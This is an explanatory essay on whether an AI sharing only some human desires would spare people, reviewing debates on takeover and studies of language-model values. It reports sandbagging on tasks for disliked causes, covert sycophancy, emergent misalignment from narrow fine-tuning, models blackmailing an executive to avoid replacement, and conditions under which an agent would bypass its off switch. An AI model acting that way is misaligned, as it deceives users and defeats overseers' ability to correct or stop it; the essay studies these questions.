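The other examples go wrong in different ways. One AI keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, then grants their wishes, and most of them ruin their own minds or lives with what they wish for. Another satisfies everyone's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love. A third counts nearly all living things as people of equal importance, and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals. A fourth copies everyone into a computer and leaves them alone, and the first few to master their new environment rule it until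 the stars die out.

Christiano thinks this makes helping people sound much harder than it is. If a creature hates the help someone offers, the normal response is to try something else, and he expects most people would do that. He doesn't think an AI needs a perfect theory of human preferences to avoid murdering anyone. Asking people first would prevent the edits and let later generations reject the values of the 2020s. It would help less with the destructive wish, where the problem is the person making it.

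Soares doubts that asking people is enough, because their preferences are not very consistent. They might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For example, someone who accepts a slightly calmer temperament every year could become unable to care about their own children. He also thinks that people given great power before they had the wisdom to use it could easily wreck themselves, as teenagers might if they could commit permanently to their current philosophy.

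Another participant in the discussion suggests that an agent worried about doing harm could leave the weaker species alone. This is a good answer to the danger of clumsy help, but it requires the agent to value restraint more than the improvements it could make, and to keep other AIs from interfering.

The exchange changed Soares's mind slightly. He agreed that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He also became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

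### Conceivable care and trained care

The list of bad readings shows that most *conceivable* ways of caring about people might turn out badly, but not that training would usually produce one of them. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet a language model trained on human writing hardly ever produces gibberish, because training does not choose strings at random. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their examples are not predictions, and their pessimism depends on a separate belief about what training does.

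There are reasons to expect training to favour ordinary forms of care. Human writing describes many people who ask before they help, and very few who help their friends by modifying them. Developers reward models for being considerate, and a model that ignored a user's objections would score badly. Christiano thinks these influences are at least as promising as the accidents of evolution that made humans kind. He accepts that someone could argue that the chance of kindness is 50 percent or somewhat lower, but not that it is close to zero.

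Soares answers that a model can talk like a caring person without caring, and he expects that even a model that did care would care about proxies for what people value. Measurements of language models' values are relevant evidence, but nobody has measured the values of an AI that could remake the world.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares says that humans stay kind partly because people can often tell who really cares about them, and those who only pretend do less well. He accepts that if developers could easily instil this sort of caring, an AI could cooperate with people even without sharing human tastes in art or humour. But people have had a lot of practice at detecting false friends among humans and very little among machines. Where nobody can tell real care from an imitation, training gives real care less of an advantage.

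Care might also fade as an AI reflects on its values. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* expects that an AI would see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. Another replies that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection towards values that were still recognisably kind. The first answers that reflection can lead to dreadful values without their seeming dreadful to whoever is reflecting, and that people sometimes reason their way to moral views that horrify their friends. Neither can point to a mind that has gone through such a process.

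Competition is another possible threat, since AIs that devote no resources to people might displace those that devote a few. A contributor to *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* argues that good strategy can make up for less competitive values, because an AI that cares about people can concentrate on growth first and help them later. The contributor therefore expects competition to erode care less if patient, consistent agents appear after only a few generations of AI. Care would also slow growth very little. If it reduced an AI's growth by a billionth in each generation, the AI would fall behind by only about a millionth after a thousand generations. The danger is greater in a short, desperate conflict, where sparing people could set an AI back by far more than a billionth.

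### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

An AI might keep people alive because they have something to sell. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
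|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and exchanges 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's 45 hot dogs. Both countries get what they want in less time.

The law assumes that Sylvania goes on existing, and doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with the Sylvanians than by taking their land. An AI would have a selfish reason to let people keep their sunlight only if people could use it to produce something worth more to the AI than what the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky thinks that would be surprising, and Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

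Others might reward an AI for sparing humans. An AI spreading through space could meet aliens or other AIs that wanted humans to survive. Greenblatt also takes seriously a stranger possibility called *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. For example, a civilisation that kept control of its own AI might reward AIs that had spared their makers, if it expected such AIs to predict the reward.

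Greenblatt relies heavily on trade of this kind. In a later comment, he estimates only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He puts the chance that trade would give them the incentive to do so at about 75 percent, as long as the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

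Those conditions are demanding. Another commenter points out that some buyers might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, and others a zoo. The AI could satisfy a wide range of customers by storing scans of people's brains and never running them. The hope is also somewhat circular, because a civilisation can reward AIs for sparing their makers only if it has first avoided losing control of its own AIs. Since the reward would come from strangers nobody has observed, it is hard to see how anyone could check the 75 percent figure.

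An AI that was still gaining power might also spare people because it wanted human allies or feared that killing people would provoke a stronger response. Soares thinks that once it had full control, it would have a reason to kill people, because they might build a second superintelligence. One reply is that a powerful AI could assign several AI guards to every person with very little of its resources. That would remove the threat without killing anyone, but people would live under guard forever.

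### Alive, well or in charge

The argument that a little care would be enough is strongest when it concerns only survival. An AI could keep everyone alive with a tiny part of its resources, so it would need only a slight preference of the right form. But Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little motivation to keep people alive might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. They would survive, but this is hardly the future people have in mind when they imagine an AI leaving them alone.

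A good life for humans under an AI's control would not necessarily take many more resources. Greenblatt thinks that after the first few decades, giving humans an entire star would use a negligible share of the AI's resources. But the AI would need a better kind of care, because it would have to find out what people wanted and respond when they changed their minds. Christiano and Soares disagree mostly about how likely this kind of care is.

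A share in governing the future is different, because an AI cannot provide it with a small fraction of its resources. If humans could veto a tenth of its plans, it would have to give up the tenth they liked least. An AI that gave human wishes a billionth of the weight in its decisions would leave people with almost no influence. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt claims that slight care would give people real influence. Christiano thinks society should strongly avoid an AI takeover even if it doesn't lead to billions of deaths, and Greenblatt expects that a takeover would probably make the future much less good. So even if they are right about survival, the argument about partly shared desires could still hold for other kinds of catastrophe.

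### When being spared is worse

An AI that cares about people in the wrong way has a reason to keep them in existence, which an indifferent AI lacks, so an AI with nearly the right values could be worse than extinction. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asks why an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trace of human spite, or of the pleasure some people take in power over others. The commenter might prefer that such an AI killed everyone. Christiano, who was objecting only to the claim that an AI would be indifferent to humans, accepts that it could well care about them in ways that conflict with what they want.

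An AI could cause great suffering without being cruel. The AI in the supplement's list that fulfils people's desires for vengeance gives them what they ask for, and this fills their world with pain. The AI that leaves digital humans under a permanent dictator may never want anyone to suffer. Greenblatt mentions another route, in which someone threatens to harm humans to extract something from whoever cares about them. He thinks it unlikely that AIs would actively want to harm people, and he expects the bad worlds that might result from accidents of training to be far less terrible than worlds designed to maximise suffering.

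How much this should worry people depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. Let $q$ be the chance that an AI which spares humanity gives people a good life, $G$ the value of that life, and $B$ the badness of the alternative, with extinction counted as zero. Being spared is better than extinction, on average, if

$$qG > (1-q)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{B}{B+G}$$

If the bad life is exactly as bad as the good one is good, $q$ must be above 50 percent. If it is ten times as bad, $q$ must be above 91 percent. Nobody knows $q$ or this ratio, and people disagree about how to compare a terrible life with no life at all. An AI that stopped when people objected, and let them leave or die if they chose, would limit $B$ even if it understood little else about what they wanted.

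## What current AI systems show

Researchers can't observe what kind of care for humans training would produce in a superintelligence, because none exists, but they can test large language models. These models look most human in conversation. They look stranger when they have to choose between outcomes, and it is often unclear how closely those choices relate to their actual behavior.

### Values in conversation

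In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied the values that Claude expresses when it talks to the public. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to use judgement and not just report facts. They then had Claude label the values that seemed to influence each answer, such as "patient wellbeing" or "historical accuracy". Human reviewers who checked the labels found them accurate 98.8 percent of the time.

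The labels covered 3,307 different values. The most common ones suit an assistant. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and human agency when they asked about the ethics of technology.

Huang and colleagues also compared their list with two standard psychological lists of human values, and every value on those lists seemed to have a counterpart on theirs. One of these, "stimulation", is close to the liking for novelty that the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's example lacks. If Claude is missing a crucial human desire, its conversations don't show which one.

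But the values Claude expresses may not guide its actions. When Claude supported what a user wanted, it repeated one of the user's values 20.1 percent of the time, so some of the range of human values it expressed presumably came from users. The researchers accept that nobody can fully work out a model's underlying values from its conversations, and that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own answers.

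### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and allowed the models to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

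They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average score $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if $x$ scores one point more than $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

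In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot, was below 1 percent. A model that chose at random would form cycles in a quarter of all groups of three, and no set of scores would predict its answers. The scores predicted the tested models' choices better as the models got larger. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the answer with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

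This is relevant to step 2 of the argument, which assumes that the agent has a preferred outcome. Heylighen describes human values as many selectors that often conflict. Language models seem to become more consistent than that as they get larger, at least when they answer questions of this kind.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny preferring people from one country over another if asked directly.

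They got these exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Suppose two countries have the same $a$ but different values of $b$. An exchange rate of ten to one then requires a difference in utility of only $a \ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. On the same curve, saving a million lives instead of one adds about $13.8a$, six times as much. Because the curve is logarithmic, a fairly moderate difference in utility produces a shocking exchange rate. The model still values people unequally, and it is hard to imagine its developers asking for that.

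Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, doubt that a model has a single set of preferences to discover. Most earlier tests used bare questions, so Trhlik and colleagues had models choose while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same from task to task, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. Such a shift would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

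The same models also compared 15 countries on qualities such as beauty, culture and democracy. The rankings differed significantly between jobs in 15 of 60 comparisons for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more capable model may therefore be more consistent within one setting but vary more between settings.

An agent whose preferences change when it writes for Reddit doesn't obviously have one favourite outcome, so step 2 doesn't describe it well. This isn't very comforting, because a company that tests its model's values in one setting learns little about its values in others, and the company can't easily test the model in a setting where it has enormous power.

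### Whether preferences guide behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models, as people often do, say they care about things they do nothing about. They first repeated the A-or-B method with seven models and again found consistent preferences. Their fitted scores predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. The researchers told them that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of three AI judges compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to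 check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, instead of no cause | 40.5% |

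The preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while pleas for effort did so in 25. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that a model will act on them elsewhere. On this view, the exchange rates in GPT-4o's answers are less alarming than they look. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but they can't have ignored the stakes entirely, because a harmful cause made their work worse within the same fiction.

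*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in games. The researchers inferred models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict the last round of each game, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions and the actual choices differed most consistently over the model's own monetary payoff. This matters because how much an AI wants for itself is especially important to know when assessing the risk of power-seeking.

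*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of preference by having 20 models begin the tasks they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of a task, the models chose the shorter one more often for dull tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Their preferences were also stronger and more consistent, which agrees with the results of Mazeika and colleagues.

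Models almost always preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produce when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this preference "leisure" seeking. An AI wrote these questions, while the alternatives came from people on Quora. Since the models also prefer well-written questions, style may explain part of the result.

Their most worrying finding concerns honesty. The models avoided questions to which the asker would not welcome an honest answer. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If two questions are otherwise alike, a model with a preference of this size chooses the more comfortable one with probability

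$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-310/400}} \approx 0.86$$

A model can be honest in every answer it gives while steering away from the questions where honesty would hurt. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. A developer who graded only the answers could miss it. It looks like a distorted version of the human desire to be kind, which doesn't lead a good doctor to avoid the patients who most need bad news.

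The researchers think many of the models' preferences do not follow from what developers reward. For example, models are rewarded for tedious work and still choose less of it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that training will leave AIs with preferences nobody asked for. These preferences are mild, though. A model that would rather explain a concept than do an estate agent's work is not obviously dangerous, and it is hard to say what an agent with far more options would do if it had such a preference.

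These results can be reconciled with the failed incentives in the writing competition, because a model's preferences may affect which task it chooses without affecting how hard it works. That would be enough for it to influence the world slightly if people let it choose its own tasks.

### Narrow training and broad changes

Partial alignment would be easier to manage if developers could repair one desire without disturbing the others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can badly disturb its behavior elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people then asked the model about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and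 argued for wiping out humanity.

This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it by training models to give bad medical advice, and even to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and that harmful training strengthens the unpleasant ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in four models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened patterns of internal activity linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened patterns linked to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting individual patterns could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, or make a misaligned one behave almost normally. However, training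 on related human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, although training on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did.

If this explanation is right, a model's values are partly linked. A model trained to be decent in one area might also be decent in others, and would seldom lack exactly one human desire. But the same mechanism could let a small training mistake damage many desires at once.

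Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of evil characters is misleading. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation. After training, the model gave more evil answers to the prompts that had been closer to those examples. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match. They saw no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to play an evil role.

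The form of the training data also mattered. Rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content shrank the effect by 52.5 percent on average. The measurements are rough, since the AI that scored evilness agreed only moderately with human raters. But if the damage does weaken with distance from the training data, a developer could run thousands of tests in the wrong area and find nothing. This resembles the problem of the thin spike in the agent's ratings, except that this flaw also affects similar cases, so someone who knew what had gone wrong in training would know roughly where to look.

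Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more doubtful about how robust these results are. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made it misbehave broadly, as expected. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to stop the misbehavior, which did not return even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

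Domingues and colleagues tried to measure the effect more carefully. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out any that were too close to the training subject. They also trained comparison models on nearly all the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no change. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity, and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

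So it matters which part of a model's conduct has gone wrong, not only how often. A developer may not be able to find out by asking the model. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and then asked the resulting models about themselves. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned.

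These experiments weaken the hope, encouraged by Grace's comparison with faces, that models that learn human values from a vast amount of text will keep them securely. The models had learned a great deal about human decency, but a comparatively small amount of further training changed how they acted. The researchers deliberately used bad data, so the experiments do not suggest that ordinary training turns models against humanity.

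### When a model goes against the people it works for

An assistant can go against someone's wishes for good reasons. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, Claude resisted the user's values 5.4 percent of the time, and its strongest resistance tended to come when someone asked for harmful or unethical material. Most people would want a decent assistant to refuse such requests. It is more worrying if the assistant resists secretly or tries to stop people from overruling it.

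The writing competition contains a small example of quiet resistance. Some prompts promised money for a harmful cause, and some models refused to take part. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed the refusals, the judges tended to prefer ordinary entries to those written for a harmful cause. For grant abstracts, they chose the harmful-cause version only 29.9 percent of the time. The researchers say the effect looks like *sandbagging*, which means doing worse than one can on purpose.

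A person might also hold back if a dreadful employer asked for help, and many of us would approve. But the user who gets a poor abstract may not know that the model held back, so nobody would have a chance to correct the model if it had misjudged the cause. An agent that overrules people for reasons it thinks are good could begin with behaviour like this.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model had ordinary business goals at a fictional firm, where it could read emails and send messages without approval. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some of the tests. Direct orders not to do so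 reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal or itself, so the rate is a poor guide to what happens in real offices. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. In one version, though, Claude blackmailed far more often when it had stated that the situation was real than when it had stated that it was a test. The experiment shows that a model can be considerate in thousands of ordinary conversations and still treat a person very badly when its goal is under threat. We would expect this from an agent that gives people too little weight, or from one that is humane only in familiar conditions. Other tests would be needed to distinguish the two.

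In choice tests by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models were more opposed to futures in which their most strongly held preferences had been reversed. This is the opposite of corrigibility, but they stress that it does not show that today's models actively resist change. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although a few capable ones did not. Stated preferences have turned out to be an unreliable guide to how much effort a model makes, so neither result is strong evidence of what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to resist change or take power by force.

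Carlsmith looked at the goals models seemed to have when they deceived people, underperformed on purpose or resisted shutdown, and found that most were familiar. The models were trying to finish a task, or to be helpful or harmless, or they had slipped into a recognisable character. They may also have come to want survival or power for its own sake. He wrote in 2025 that he had yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, but that this could change quickly.

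This is evidence against one picture of the danger, in which the AI wants something like paperclips. It does little to weaken the argument that an AI sharing some human desires could still cause a catastrophe. An AI that takes control because it wants to be helpful or to prevent harm has a desire that people recognise, but it doesn't have enough regard for their right to say no.

### Strange motives and safe conduct

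Carlsmith gives a reason to expect models to have fairly human motives. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness mean early in its training, so later training can build on those ideas. He grants that a model could understand them without caring about them. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look alien if we really understood them. Some published examples of models' private reasoning gave him a creepy impression of a strange mind.

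Such a mind could still be safe, in his view, if it turned down every chance it actually got to seize power. Its motives for refusing would concern actions more than distant outcomes, just as an honest cashier doesn't work out what the shop will do with its money before deciding not to steal it. An AI with no liking for novelty could easily refuse in this way. It would satisfy step 1 of the argument but never reach step 3, and humans would stay in charge and could have as much variety as they wanted.

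This standard is easier to meet than perfect values, but it is still demanding, and it is hard to tell when a model has met it. Suppose that developers give a model $n$ chances to go rogue and it refuses every time. If its true rate of going rogue is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

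$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if copies of the model met a million similar chances to fail in ordinary use, they might fail about 300 times. People could probably deal with 300 failures from most of today's models, but a single failure could be catastrophic if the model were able to take over. The calculation also assumes that the chances in the tests resemble the real ones. That assumption would be wrong if the model could tell when it was being tested, or if its behaviour changed from job to job, as it did in the experiments of Trhlik and colleagues.

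Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and that his argument doesn't make AIs that fake good behaviour any less worrying. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to count on smarter-than-human AIs to keep refusing power if their motives are alien. He hopes people can use AIs of more moderate ability to learn how to make later AIs safe.

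Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that we would be safe if AI systems reliably refused to seize power, but still expect that they won't. In that case, they disagree with Carlsmith about how well good behaviour will carry over to more capable systems. So far it has carried over fairly well, though imperfectly, to new situations. The counterevidence includes the blackmail experiment and the ease with which a little bad data can undo a model's good behaviour.

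### Can any of this count against the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the case for doom is unfalsifiable. Pessimists can say that they predicted a model's bad behavior, and they can explain good behavior by saying that the model is too weak to misbehave or is pretending. None of the experiments described here involves an agent that could get exactly what it wants and keep people from interfering, so no result from them could directly confirm or contradict the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares.

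The argument about partly shared desires could be true even if nobody can test it safely as a whole. It depends on smaller claims, and researchers can test some of these now. Similarly, engineers can't find out in advance what will happen the first time a new dam fills, but they can test the concrete and survey the rock.

The results on tedious tasks and uncomfortable questions support the prediction that training produces preferences nobody intended. The prediction would have lost support if such preferences had faded in more capable models. The assumption that agents become more consistent as they become more capable held up well in choice tests within a single setting, but rather badly across settings. The writing competition was a fair test of the assumption that a model's preferences will drive its behaviour, and the assumption failed. Some of these findings are weak evidence for the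 argument, and others are weak evidence against it.

The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a stronger objection to some people's certainty about the conclusion than to the argument itself. If a pessimist would have been just as confident after a decade of excellent behaviour, the behaviour of current models can't be one of their reasons. Optimists have the same problem if they dismiss every bad result as the product of an artificial test. It would help if both sides said beforehand what they expected the next generation of models to do.

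Byrnes also questions whether evidence from today's chatbots applies to other kinds of AI, in which he expects human-like kindness to fade. Language models get much of their manner from imitating people, who are often kind. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error would have no such example to copy. If he is right, even a perfect record for today's chatbots would be weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

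Training could shift gradually from imitation to reinforcement learning, even if developers have no plans to discard human writing, from which their models learn most of what they know. Companies already follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, and in the comparison of DeepSeek models mentioned earlier, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws far more often. Researchers could check Byrnes's prediction by repeating the same tests of kindness as the share of reinforcement learning grows. If a model stayed kind when kindness no longer helped it score well, that would be much more reassuring than another year of polite conversations.

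## What changes if humans can still correct the agent

An agent with an incomplete goal does lasting harm only if nobody stops it in time. Step 3 of the argument supposes that humans have already lost the power to stop it. If they still have that power, they can watch what the agent does, notice what its goal leaves out, and change the goal before the loss becomes serious.

### Changing the goal along the way

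Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe how a robot pursuing a fixed, incomplete goal can ruin what the goal omits. They also studied a case in which a human can replace the goal. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new goal, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off. Each goal can still cover only some of the attributes that people care about.

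This isn't enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of community well-being while gaining a penny of advertising revenue. Its proxy would still go up, so a human who had to allow for the worst case would switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it takes resources from an attribute only if it uses them for something its proxy includes.

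If the robot is efficient, the human should build the proxy from the attributes that are currently most sensitive, meaning those where a small amount of additional resources adds the most utility. As long as the world stays close to its current state, any increase in that proxy also increases utility. The human then has to choose the attributes again before the robot moves the world too far from that state.

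In the recommender example, revenue starts at 2, engagement quality at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. Utility is most sensitive to the lowest attributes, so revenue plus quality is the right proxy at first. Suppose the system raises these two by reducing only diversity. When revenue, quality and diversity all reach 4.62, utility has risen from 18 to 19.86. The guarantee ends there, because utility is now equally sensitive to all three attributes and the proxy can include only two. A system with a fixed proxy would keep reducing diversity, but a human who was checking would stop it.

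The system still falls slightly short of the best possible state, which has a utility of 20. The human can get it there by naming only the most and least sensitive attributes at each check and having the robot leave the others unchanged. The system would then trade some well-being for revenue, then some for quality, and so on until all four attributes stood at 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best state when attributes bring diminishing returns, though they admit that both parts of it would be hard to put into practice.

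These results seriously challenge the argument about partly shared desires, because people still get nearly everything they want even though the robot never acquires the desires it lacks.

Correction works only if the human can see how things stand, including attributes such as well-being that designers left out of the goal because they are hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often the human steps in. If it works ten times as fast, the human has to check ten times as often. Otherwise it could do serious damage between checks, and some losses can't be undone.

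A capable agent could break the condition about speed just by being good at its job. It could also stop people from replacing its goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their solution depends on the agent not doing this. The robot in their model never takes its next proxy into account, but an agent that could plan ahead would have a reason to protect its current goal.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study when an agent would want to leave its off switch working. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When it has thought of an action, it can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

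Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the result on average is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who knows which case is the real one, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth

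$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Deferring is best because the human knows whether the action would do harm and the robot doesn't. If the human presses the switch, they prevent harm that the robot never wanted to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

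The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it shrinks further if the human makes mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the action is good and $e$ the chance that the human makes the wrong decision, whichever case is real. Deferring is then worth

$$10q(1-e) - 20(1-q)e$$

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring | What it does instead |
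|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all | Acts |

The unsure robot in the top row is safe even with a human who often makes mistakes, and when it stops deferring, it does nothing. The robot that is 99 percent confident would bypass a human who made three mistakes in a hundred decisions. A robot that is certain gains nothing from deferring, even to a human who never makes mistakes.

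Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off under the more realistic assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also think that overriding the human is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Designers have reason not to make a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with hardly any idea of what people want can't pick out an action worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty reduced the robot's performance more when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that it will be harder to preserve oversight of systems that make complicated decisions.

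The robot in this game has no desires of its own, unlike the agent in the argument about partly shared desires. Suppose an agent cares about the human's utility exactly as the robot does, but the action would also give it $v$ points of something the human doesn't care about. Acting at once is now worth $-2 + v$. Deferring to a perfect human is worth $6 + 0.6v$, because the human allows the action 60 percent of the time. The agent bypasses the human only if $v$ exceeds 20.

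An agent with a foreign desire can still leave its switch alone if that desire is weak enough compared with its concern for people, and then step 3 of the argument doesn't hold. If the foreign desire is strong, the agent will override people even if it knows that they judge their own interests perfectly.

### What the human doesn't know

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a robot with no foreign desires might not defer. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants.

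Her answer could be misleading, though. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps to herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is $\varepsilon$, asking is worth

$$40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent, and then Rob books without asking. Rob might also listen to Alice and book whatever she says. An agent can value information from people without letting them decide.

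If Alice really is that likely to want the room, Rob is arguably right to book it. Neth agrees that this may be reasonable when Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

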